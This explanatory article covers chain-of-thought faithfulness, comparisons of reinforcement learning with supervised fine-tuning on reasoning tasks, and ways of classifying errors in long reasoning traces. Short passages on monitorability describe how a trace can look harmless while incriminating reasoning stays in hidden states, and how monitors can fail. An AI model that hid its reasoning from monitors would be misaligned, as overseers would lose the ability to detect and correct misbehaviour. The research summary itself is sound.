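# Chain-of-thought faithfulness and reasoning errors under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

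## What a reasoning trace is and what it means for one to be faithful

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), is the text a large language model writes before its final answer to a question. On a mathematics problem it can run from a few lines to dozens of pages, with calculations, restatements of the problem, false starts and remarks such as "Wait, no". Models that write a trace first do better on many tasks than models that answer at once, and since 2024 developers have trained "reasoning models" specifically to write long traces. Most of this text is in ordinary language, so researchers read it to find where a solution went wrong, see what a round of training changed, or watch for misbehaviour.

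Anyone who reads a trace for any of these purposes assumes that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers call this property faithfulness. The standard forms of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the two kinds of training that most shape current traces, do not reward faithfulness.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In one forward pass, the model turns each token in the text so far into a list of numbers, then transforms these lists through a series of layers. The intermediate lists are called hidden states. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, each layer can also use the hidden states of earlier tokens. The model's final output is a probability for each token in the vocabulary that it comes next. The software samples one token from those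 probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, including both the trace and the answer.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the question, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ joins the new token to the end of the text. Nothing else carries over from one pass to the next. (Real systems keep a cache of hidden states to save time, but the cache holds only what the model could recompute from the tokens.) Their analogy is a person in a room with a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word before each reset. That person would write down intermediate results, would leave out whatever they worked out in their head within the ten seconds, and might use abbreviations that nobody else could read.

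Writing out intermediate steps helps a model because its number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence in one pass. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain that information moves up through the layers and on to later tokens, but never back down. A result computed in the upper layers can return to the lower ones only if the model writes it out as a token, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text somewhere. A trace can therefore carry part of a computation as well as describe it. It need not carry all of it, because later tokens can also draw on the hidden states of earlier ones, which lets work that never appears in words affect the answer.

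### What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning grade

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token. For a problem $x$ and an example solution $y^*$ of $T$ tokens, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, give the loss, a form of cross-entropy, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

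Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable weights $\theta$, and $y^*_{<t}$ is the part of the example before position $t$. A position adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives the example's next token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Lowering the sum over all positions trains the model to match the example's wording and notation as much as the order of its steps.

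The examples usually come from a stronger "teacher" model, an arrangement known as distillation. A common way to choose among the teacher's attempts is rejection sampling, which means sampling several and discarding those with wrong final answers. Woodward and colleagues had three teachers attempt each problem five times and kept the traces that ended in the correct result. Because this filter checks only final answers, it keeps a trace that contains a bad step but ends in the right answer, and SFT then teaches the bad step as strongly as the good ones.

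Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example solution. The model makes its own attempts and an automatic check accepts or rejects each final answer. In the physics study the final answer was a short Python function, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if the function passed every test case and 0 otherwise. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training, samples $K$ attempts at the same problem and scores each one against the group:

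$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r + \delta}$$

The reward of attempt $i$ is $r_i$, the group's mean reward is $\bar r$, its standard deviation is $s_r$, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score $A_i$, called the advantage, then enters the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

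The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clipping stops one batch of attempts from changing the model too much.

If 8 of 32 attempts succeed (32 is the group size in the physics study), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets +5.57. If all 32 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

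Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training makes a faulty derivation more probable if it happens to reach the right answer, and a sound one less probable if a slip in the last line makes the answer wrong. Woodward and colleagues show that, to a first approximation and ignoring clipping, the part of the GRPO loss that covers successful attempts is the SFT loss with those attempts as the examples. But SFT grades every token against a reference text, whereas RL with a reward for the outcome alone grades the answer and applies that grade to everything before it. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace in this kind of RL to the model's hidden activations, which also receive no direct supervision and change only insofar as they help produce a rewarded answer.

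Direct preference optimisation (DPO), another common method, trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one.

This research often uses two measures of success: mean@k, the average success rate over $k$ attempts at a problem, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. On the easiest problem set of Woodward and colleagues, the model had a mean@5 of 39.4% and a pass@5 of 65.5% before the training under study, so it could solve many problems on some attempts but not reliably.

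### Faithful, correct, plausible, legible

The modern use of "faithful" owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), written before long traces were common. They distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately represents the process behind a model's output, from a plausible one, which convinces people. They warn of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made that prediction.

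Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because a person who could recognise the model's true process would not need the explanation. Reference solutions written by people cannot measure it either, because they show what the model should have done, while a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to show what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the process it explains leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a case where the two differ.

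Faithfulness is also different from correctness, which means that the steps are true and follow from one another, and from legibility, which means only that a reader can follow the text. The sum 36 + 59 is enough to illustrate these differences.

Suppose a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; the answer is 95". Every step is right. Suppose also that the model's first forward pass had already settled on 95, and that it would have answered 95 whatever it wrote in between. The trace is then correct, plausible, legible and unfaithful. Something close to this has happened. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recount a study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found that the model handled this very sum partly with features resembling a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. Asked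 how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits. (That was an account on request, after the fact, but a trace can misdescribe the computation in the same way.)

Now suppose the model writes "6 + 9 = 14, write 4, carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; the answer is 94". A researcher changes the 14 to 15 and the 4 to 5, then lets the model continue from there, and it answers 95. This shows that the written mistake produced the wrong answer. The trace is wrong but faithful, which makes it far more useful than the first for studying errors.

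Barez and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which the steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the trace must include all the important causes, and the reasoning must be sound, meaning that it meets normal standards of logic. They concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly. Requiring it would classify a trace that accurately reports bad reasoning as unfaithful, and this is the case that error analysis most needs to recognise.

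Experimenters test three narrower properties. Disclosure means that the trace mentions a factor that changed the answer. Dependence means that the answer changes when someone cuts, edits or replaces the trace. Sufficiency means that a reader could recover the answer from the trace alone.

A trace can have one of these properties without the others. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, describe a trace that an outsider can check line by line although the model's answer never relied on it, as with the first sum above. They also describe the reverse, an answer that depends on notes too vague for anyone else to use. Disclosure can also fail independently. Suppose the prompt mentions that a professor guessed 97, and the trace works through the digits and arrives at 97 without mentioning the professor. A reader can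 recover the answer from the trace and still not learn where it came from.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe faithfulness in terms of a prompt $P$, a trace $C$ and an answer $A$. A trace is sufficient when $H(A \mid C)$, the uncertainty about the answer once the trace is known, is low. It is complete when $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, meaning the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what is in the trace; an unmentioned hint breaks this condition. It is necessary when changing $C$ changes $A$. Necessity corresponds to dependence, and it is the only one of the three that cannot be established by reading, because testing it requires intervening on the trace. Papers do not yet use these terms consistently. Yu and colleagues define "sufficiency" as the answer being independent of the question once the trace is given, which Jia and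 colleagues call completeness, so two papers that report sufficiency scores may have measured different things.

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning process and compare the trace with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every test of faithfulness is therefore a proxy with its own assumptions. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures gave divergent results on the same data, so a claim that a model "is faithful" means little unless the test is named.

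### Competing accounts of the trace

Researchers disagree about what the text in a trace is for. Barez and colleagues see much of it as justification after the fact. Models follow hints in their prompts without mentioning them, and they sometimes correct errors without acknowledging them. In one illustration, a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides, and ends with the right perimeter. Barez and colleagues attribute such gaps to the transformer architecture. To solve 24 ÷ 3, a transformer may recall the answer, recognize 24 from the eight times table and work out the division in parallel, but a sentence can describe only one of these methods at a time.

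The same paper used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought, from April 2024 to June 2025, by their claims about interpretability. In 21.7% of them, the central method or safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a reply to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, argues that a trace can omit a hint without being unfaithful, since no step-by-step narrative could include everything that happens inside a transformer. Barez and colleagues now accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Many of their examples also involve sums that a model can do in a single pass, with little need for written reasoning, and they suggest that traces may be more faithful on harder problems.

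Korbak and colleagues argue that models use the trace as working memory on hard problems. When a task needs enough steps in sequence, the model has to write out some of its reasoning, and people can by default understand that text because models learn from human writing. They distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a propensity to do so, which further training could remove. Some evidence from Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) fits this view. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* looked for steps that substantially changed the probability of a model's final answer. Responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one such step, and responses to easier problems did so less often.

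The working-memory view leads to a more practical goal than faithfulness, called monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two parts of it, legibility and coverage. Coverage is whether the trace contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, likewise recommends treating the trace as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as a story about the model's reasoning. METR asks whether the trace contains enough for developers to monitor a model in practice, which is a weaker requirement than containing everything. Even a trace that the model needs for its answer may not meet this requirement.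 Korbak and colleagues warn that a trace could contain harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the hidden states, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on traces that the model demonstrably needed for its answer.

Levy and colleagues agree that the tokens contribute to the answer but draw a different conclusion. They see a trace as the state of a computation, written for use in the next forward pass, and that role doesn't require it to communicate anything to people. They compare it to a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term is a sum of products of the earlier ones. To reach 42, the program stores 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. It needs these values, but they don't explain how it got 42 because they leave out the multiplications and additions. A second program could add 10 to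 every value it stores and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would work equally well, but its stored values would mislead anyone who took them at face value.

The second program shows that such codes are possible, but Levy and colleagues do not claim that language models use them routinely. They accept that training on human text may push models towards using words in their normal sense. The first program is more worrying for error analysis because it does not need such a code. If the stored 14 were a 13, the next value would be 40. A reader could see that the 13 was wrong and that it made the next value wrong, but not which of the unwritten operations had failed.

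In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that intermediate tokens raise accuracy but argue that this gives readers no reason to trust what the tokens appear to mean. They point out that after a model writes "aha", the next forward pass differs from the last only in having that one extra token in its input. They speculate that a trace is a learned addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person could make sense of it.

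The main experimental support for Kambhampati and colleagues' view comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), which trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. A model trained without traces solved 10.0% of test mazes. Training on correct records of a search algorithm raised this to 79.9%, and training on records that belonged to other mazes raised it to 83.3%, so the gain in this setting did not depend on the traces having relevant content. It is less clear how far the result extends to large models that reason in English, although the paper reports largely similar results from fine-tuning a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. Kambhampati and colleagues do not rule out readable reasoning in traces, but they say that the readability may be accidental and that outcome-based RL could gradually remove it.

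All of these accounts are compatible with the tokens affecting the answer. They differ on whether a passage does what its words suggest, which may well vary between models, problems, and sentences within the same trace.

### Why error analysis needs a faithfulness test

Du and colleagues give an example of that last possibility. In one attempt at a competition geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important. To measure their effect, the researchers restarted the model many times from just before and just after each step and counted how often it reached its original final answer. The first remark made no difference, but the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised the probability of reaching that answer from about 52%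 to about 94%.

They then asked language models to pick out the influential steps from the text alone. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. A model fine-tuned for the task came close to that score on responses with wrong answers, but remained far below it on responses with right answers. This is moderately good news for error analysis, which deals mostly with wrong answers, but the restart experiments are still needed because the fine-tuned model had to learn from them.

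An analyst who classifies errors by reading a trace assumes that the trace is faithful, which is what these experiments test. Barez and colleagues use diagnosing a model's errors from its trace as their example of a method that fails if the trace is unfaithful. In their triangle example, an annotator would correctly record an arithmetic error at "16", but that error didn't affect the answer, because the model used 13 to compute it. In a rollout that ends in a wrong answer, a harmless error like this can appear a few lines from the real cause, and the annotator would count both equally. Correcting each one in turn and letting the model continue would distinguish them.

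Judging a model by the errors in its traces is especially risky when comparing it before and after training, because the quality of its traces and the quality of its answers can move in opposite directions. Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to a maze model they had trained on correct search records. Its accuracy on one set of test mazes rose from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the share of its correct solutions that came with a valid trace fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

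## Setting up a fair comparison of RL and SFT

The maze experiment compared a model with an earlier version of itself, which shows what one round of training did. To learn whether RL and SFT have different effects, researchers need two trained models that differ only in training method. Both should start from the same model and train on the same problems with similar amounts of compute. Researchers then test both on problems that neither was trained on, using the same sampling settings.

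Sampling settings alone can make RL and SFT models score differently. Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen, so changing it can raise or lower accuracy without any training. Traces cut off by a length limit are counted as wrong, which penalises the method that produces longer traces. The number of attempts matters because pass@k rises with k and small samples are noisy. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is about 22 percentage points with five attempts and 5 points with a hundred.

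Researchers who cannot afford to train their own models often compare published ones. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*. They gave every model the same temperature (0.6), length limit (16,000 tokens) and number of attempts (256), and they warn that prompt templates and response length need careful attention. But separate projects had trained the models on different problems, and sampling settings cannot correct for those differences.

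### The quantum field theory study

Woodward and colleagues trained both models themselves, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and using 1,026 "easy" synthetic problems in quantum field theory. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the problems, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-5 solved in one attempt. They trained one model on these problems with GRPO and the other with SFT on correct traces by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger open model. An answer counted as correct only if its code matched a reference solution to within 0.000001 on every test input, typically five.

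They tested the models on three synthetic problem sets, on problems adapted from arXiv physics papers and from textbooks and exercise books, and on TPBench, a private benchmark written by physicists. Each model made 100 attempts per problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The table gives mean@5 as a percentage.

| Test set | Problems | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
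| Synthetic, easy | 80 | 39.4 ± 1.8 | 54.1 ± 1.4 | 58.4 ± 1.7 |
| Synthetic, medium | 80 | 26.7 ± 1.5 | 43.2 ± 1.4 | 45.4 ± 1.6 |
| Synthetic, hard | 80 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 0.5 ± 0.3 |
| Adapted from arXiv papers | 333 | 19.1 ± 0.6 | 25.0 ± 0.6 | 19.5 ± 0.6 |
| Adapted from textbooks and exercises | 480 | 8.8 ± 0.4 | 14.4 ± 0.5 | 10.1 ± 0.5 |
| TPBench | 57 | 25.7 ± 1.6 | 31.4 ± 1.4 | 29.0 ± 1.5 |

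SFT did better on the easy and medium synthetic problems, and RL did better on all the human-written ones. The gap was widest on the arXiv problems, where RL gained 5.9 points and SFT gained almost nothing.

Woodward and colleagues drew five of the 100 attempts at each problem, averaged over the whole set, and repeated this 1,000 times. The ± figure is the standard deviation of those averages. It covers chance variation in sampling answers from a finished model, but not in training, since each column describes a single trained model. It also doesn't cover the choice of problems, and another 80 easy problems might well have given a different gap from the 4.3 points between SFT and RL. The arXiv result is safer because it has four times as many problems and a larger gap.

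The starting model's original training may have included some of the textbook and arXiv material. That probably doesn't explain RL's advantage, because RL gained about as much on the private TPBench (5.7 points) as on the two public sets (5.6 and 5.9).

RL took 640 GPU-hours, far more than SFT. Generating the SFT data for three teacher models and all three difficulty levels took 144 GPU-hours, and training on the easy traces took another 5. Even counting all 144 hours toward this one model, SFT used less than a quarter as much compute as RL. The comparison therefore shows what each recipe achieved with the compute it used, but not what SFT would have achieved with as much compute as RL.

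### What still differed between the two models

The SFT model learned from another model's work. Those traces contained physics that the student may not have known, in a style that was not its own, and the choice of teacher mattered a great deal. Woodward and colleagues repeated the SFT run with other teachers and measured accuracy on the easy set:

| Source of the SFT traces | Training problems the teacher solved | Average trace length (tokens) | Student's accuracy |
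|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7% | about 5,200 | 58.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91.4% | about 2,000 | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 96.0% | about 11,700 | 47.3% |
| All three combined | – | – | 50.4% |

The weakest teacher produced the best student. Woodward and colleagues suggest that its traces were closest to the student's own in length and in how often they contained reflection and backtracking, so SFT strengthened the student's existing reasoning patterns instead of replacing them. They did not test this explanation separately. The table does show that the choice of teacher changed accuracy by 11 points, more than twice the gap between SFT and RL. With either of the other teachers, SFT would have scored below RL's 54.1% on the easy set too.

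RL also had outside help, since a frontier model wrote its problems and reference answers, so Woodward and colleagues describe both experiments as forms of distillation. But RL never gave the model a worked solution and could only reinforce solutions that the model already found at least occasionally. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 28% of groups of 32 attempts will contain a success. In SFT, a teacher's trace can supply a solution that the student would hardly ever have found.

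The pass@5 figures fit this difference, at least near the training data. On the easy set, SFT raised pass@5 from 65.5% to 79.9%, while RL raised it to only 71.5%. On the arXiv problems, however, SFT barely changed it (33.0% before, 32.2% after), so whatever new solutions the teacher supplied were of little use there. RL raised it to 39.8%.

The amount of training data also differed. Each RL step used 32 attempts at each of four problems, so the final RL model, taken from step 2,200, had learned from about 280,000 attempts. The SFT model went through 3,761 traces five times. These traces covered 900 of the 1,026 problems, because the teacher never solved the other 126.

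Woodward and colleagues start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which they call the "base" model, although that word usually means a model that has only been pretrained. Matsutani and colleagues list it as the SFT version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its SFT traces came from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with RL. The field theory study therefore compares SFT followed by RL with SFT followed by more SFT. Its results describe what each method adds to a model that already writes long traces.

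Earlier SFT can change what RL achieves. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that SFT before RL helps mainly when the base model is weak and can hurt when it is strong. It also reports that some methods seemed to beat plain SFT-then-RL only because of bugs in the training software. The starting model also mattered in Woodward and colleagues' experiments. When they tried RL on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a smaller and already heavily optimised model, they could not improve on its initial performance.

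Two smaller problems affect the scores on the synthetic sets. Woodward and colleagues picked the RL checkpoint by its validation score and the teacher by its student's score on the easy validation set, so both methods' easy-set results are probably slightly too high. After the RL run, they discovered that some problem statements revealed part of the solution. Correcting the validation set lowered the RL model's score from about 60% to 54%. The accuracies above use the corrected statements, but the RL model was trained before the correction.

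### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

The field theory results, with SFT ahead near the training data and RL ahead further away, resemble a claim that became a slogan in 2025. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a street navigation task, then tested it under changed rules. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation task used compass directions in training, and "left" and "right" in the test.

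On the text version of the card game, accuracy under the new rules rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with RL and fell to 3.4% with SFT. On text navigation, accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with SFT. Here too, the RL model had first been trained with SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise its output format.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared RL and SFT using models closer to ordinary reasoning models. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one with GRPO and the other with SFT on correct traces from Qwen3-32B. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 27.7% to 53.8% with RL and to 49.8% with SFT. On four tests of tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, the average rose from 45.7%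 to 53.2% with RL but fell to 21.1% with SFT. RL also changed the model's hidden states and token probabilities less than SFT did. An audit of more than 20 published models gave results in the same direction.

The audit relied on a "transferability index", which needs careful reading. It divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain on mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

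Here $\Delta R$ is the mean of (new score − old score) / old score over a group of tests, and "non" stands for the non-reasoning tests. A small gain in mathematics makes the denominator small and the index extreme, so the raw scores are better evidence than the index. For example, Huan and colleagues trained a second SFT model on shorter answers, written with the teacher's thinking mode switched off. It scored better than the first SFT model on the non-reasoning tests (29.0% against 21.1%), but its index was far worse (−250 against −41) because it had improved so little at mathematics.

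*Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that RL also consistently beat SFT at legal translation, and cites similar results for document classification and medical questions. Later work disputes whether the gap comes from SFT itself or from how researchers usually carry it out.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They built a fake test that stated the new rules in the prompt but scored answers by the old ones. On Sokoban, the SFT models did about as well on this test as on the original task. They could still solve the puzzle, but they followed the old rules regardless of the instructions, which had been identical in every training example. Varying the instructions during training largely fixed this. Handling harder puzzles as well required training on worked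 traces instead of bare answers. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL.

Training time explains part of Huan and colleagues' result. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics traces. After one epoch (one pass through the data), they saw the same weak transfer. Over eight epochs, performance outside mathematics first fell, then recovered and passed its starting level. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose overall from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. The recovery depended on good data and a capable model. However, the trained models more often reasoned their way into answering harmful requests. The experiments varied only SFT, so they show that SFT can generalise but not that it matches RL.

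Stopping too early probably doesn't explain the field theory result, because Woodward and colleagues trained for five epochs and found equivalent performance with up to ten. They did encounter a similar problem, though. The SFT model's loss showed signs of overtraining from about step 100, but its accuracy on the easy set kept rising, from 44.6% to 58.4%. If they had stopped at that point, they would have reported that RL did better than SFT on every test set.

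The quantity of data is a more serious concern. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, note that comparisons usually give RL and SFT the same problems but not the same number of attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct trace per problem scored lower than RL. SFT came close to RL's score when it had as many correct traces for each problem as RL had produced, about 39,000 in all. It matched RL's score when it had as many traces as RL had produced in total, about 138,000, even though some 98,000 of them ended in wrong answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that failed attempts still contain useful correct steps, and that larger sets include more of the rare solution methods that carry over to other subjects.

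The source of the traces also mattered here. At one trace per problem, traces from the RL-trained version of the student transferred better than traces from the stronger Qwen3-14B, which fits the teacher results in the field theory study. The SFT model that finally beat RL learned from a large mixture, 90% of it from the RL-trained model. Lin and colleagues likewise took their traces from a model they first trained with RL on each task. Both papers give good evidence that the SFT loss itself does not prevent generalisation, but neither shows that SFT could have done as well without RL to produce the data.

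The field theory study gave SFT about four traces for each problem that the teacher solved, which is very few by the standard of Hou and colleagues. Woodward and colleagues also trained SFT models on medium problems and on all three difficulty levels together, and these made larger overall gains on the human-written sets than the model trained on easy traces. Some of RL's lead on those sets may therefore come from comparing it with an SFT model trained on a small set of easy traces. A stricter test would give SFT as many attempts as RL used, generated by the starting model itself, which would remove both the teacher and the difference in quantity.

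## Turning long traces into error counts

Accuracy scores show how much RL and SFT improved the field theory model, but not which mistakes each method removed. To identify those mistakes, Woodward and colleagues classified the errors in about 3,100 failed rollouts. For each method, they chose the 20 problems on which accuracy had risen most and examined every failure among 100 rollouts per problem from the starting model and 100 from the trained one.

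Many of these traces ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and it is rarely practical for people to read that much text. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark in which people judged each step of AI-written solutions to hard mathematics problems, took more than 500 hours of labour. It contains 200 solutions, according to *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), so each took about two and a half hours. At that rate, checking the field theory rollouts would take nearly 8,000 hours. Woodward and colleagues instead used the open-weight language model gpt-oss-120B, which had also been one of their SFT teachers.

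### Designs that failed

They first gave a strong model the whole trace and the reference solution and asked it to find the errors. This failed on traces longer than 10,000 tokens, because reasoning models constantly backtrack, drop an approach and start again. The strong model often attributed the failure to a mistake in an approach that the reasoning model had already abandoned.

They then tried judging one line at a time, but the analyser couldn't determine whether a line was right without the rest of the derivation. Lines also don't correspond one to one with steps, since applying one integration identity can take several lines and a single line can contain several operations.

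Another design gave each problem its own list of common mistakes. The lists described individual problems well but could not be combined into error totals for all the problems.

A shared list of categories solved that problem, but with many labels, the analyser often chose a different one when it ran again on the same material. Human experts reviewed these changes and found that both labels were often equally valid, so Woodward and colleagues cut the list to four.

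### The distil-then-classify pipeline

The final design has three stages. In the first, the analyser splits the reference solution into steps, each a self-contained operation such as doing an integral. It receives the solution with numbered lines and returns only where each step begins and ends, so it cannot change the text. The final code goes into a separate file.

In the second stage, if the model's trace is longer than a set length, the analyser deletes repeated reasoning (keeping the last version), abandoned approaches, expressions of self-doubt and filler such as "Let me think". It must not rewrite, summarise or reorder anything, because a model that summarises a faulty derivation might correct it without saying so. The analyser then marks the steps in what remains. A trace of 10,000 tokens shrinks to between 5 and 15 steps in the model's own words.

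In the third stage, the analyser compares these steps with the reference steps. It matches operations that do the same job, even if they come in a different order, so a valid alternative method should not count as an error. It also compares the two pieces of code side by side, with instructions to look for hard-coded values, missing parameters and mismatched variables. Before Woodward and colleagues added the code comparison, the analyser frequently missed bugs.

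The analyser lists every error it finds and gives each one a category and a severity. A major error significantly affected the reasoning or the answer, and a minor one did not materially change the result. The analyser also names one primary category for the whole rollout, the one most responsible for the wrong answer. A fixed lookup table converts any stray labels, such as "sign error", into one of the four categories:

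| Category | What it covers | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Misremembered physics, misreading the problem, contradicting an earlier result | The model writes that the matrix $\gamma^5$ squares to $-\mathbb{I}$; it squares to $\mathbb{I}$ |
| Mathematical | Wrong algebra, signs, factors, derivatives or integrals | The model expands $(2x-1)^2$ as $x^2-2x+1$; the correct expansion is $4x^2-4x+1$ |
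| Logical | Invalid deductions, circular reasoning, unjustified assumptions | The model derives that an amplitude grows as $z^2$, then concludes that it scales as $z^{-2}$ |
| Executional | Mistakes in turning the derivation into code | The model derives $C = 1/4$, then writes $C = 1/3$ in the code |

The definitions overlap even in these examples. The logical error contradicts the model's own earlier result, and the definition of a factual error also covers such contradictions.

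The output is a count $N_c$ of major errors in each category $c$. Dividing it by the number of incorrect rollouts $W$ gives the error frequency:

$$f_c = \frac{N_c}{W}$$

The analyser judges severity and primary category by reading alone, although both are claims about what caused the wrong answer. Du and colleagues' restart experiments showed that capable models are only moderately good at identifying influential steps this way. Traces with right answers also contain errors. Wang, Singh and colleagues had a panel of models examine 1,920 attempts by one model at problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The panel found 4.86 errors per trace when the answer was wrong and 0.99 when it was right. The field theory study analysed only wrong answers, so it has no baseline for how many errors are harmless.

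### Other ways to sort the same mistakes

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, sorted errors by hand on much simpler material. They collected 601 wrong traces from a 1-billion-parameter model working on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After reading 30 of them, they defined six error types. Two of the researchers then classified the traces using a shared rubric, because a judge model might have introduced its own errors. At least one type applied to 93.5% of the traces. The researchers later planted the same six types in training data.

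One of their examples concerns a class in which two-thirds of the students have brown eyes and half of those have black hair. Six students have both. The correct solution is 6 × 2 = 12 students with brown eyes, then 12 × 3/2 = 18 in the class. The six types change it as follows:

- **Calculation:** 6 × 2 = 10.4.
- **Hallucination:** 8 × 2 = 16, with an 8 that appears nowhere in the problem.
- **Operator:** 12 × 3 × 2 = 72, multiplying by 2 instead of dividing.
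- **Operand:** 2 × 3/2 = 3, using a number from elsewhere in the solution.
- **Added step:** 6 × 2 × 6 = 72.
- **Forgotten step:** 12 × 3 = 36, leaving out the division by 2.

These types work well for short chains of arithmetic, but they have no place for a misremembered fact or a bad plan.

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined whether RL mainly fixes planning. After reviewing failures by hand, they defined four categories and gave GPT-4o the reference solution to help it assign one category to each failed rollout. The categories were an attempt barely related to the problem, a low-level execution mistake, a flaw in the high-level plan, and an answer that was acceptable after all. They reported the results as planning errors against all others. GPT-4o had to pick the single most significant reason, so a rollout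 with a bad plan and three algebra slips would count once, while the field theory pipeline would record all four errors.

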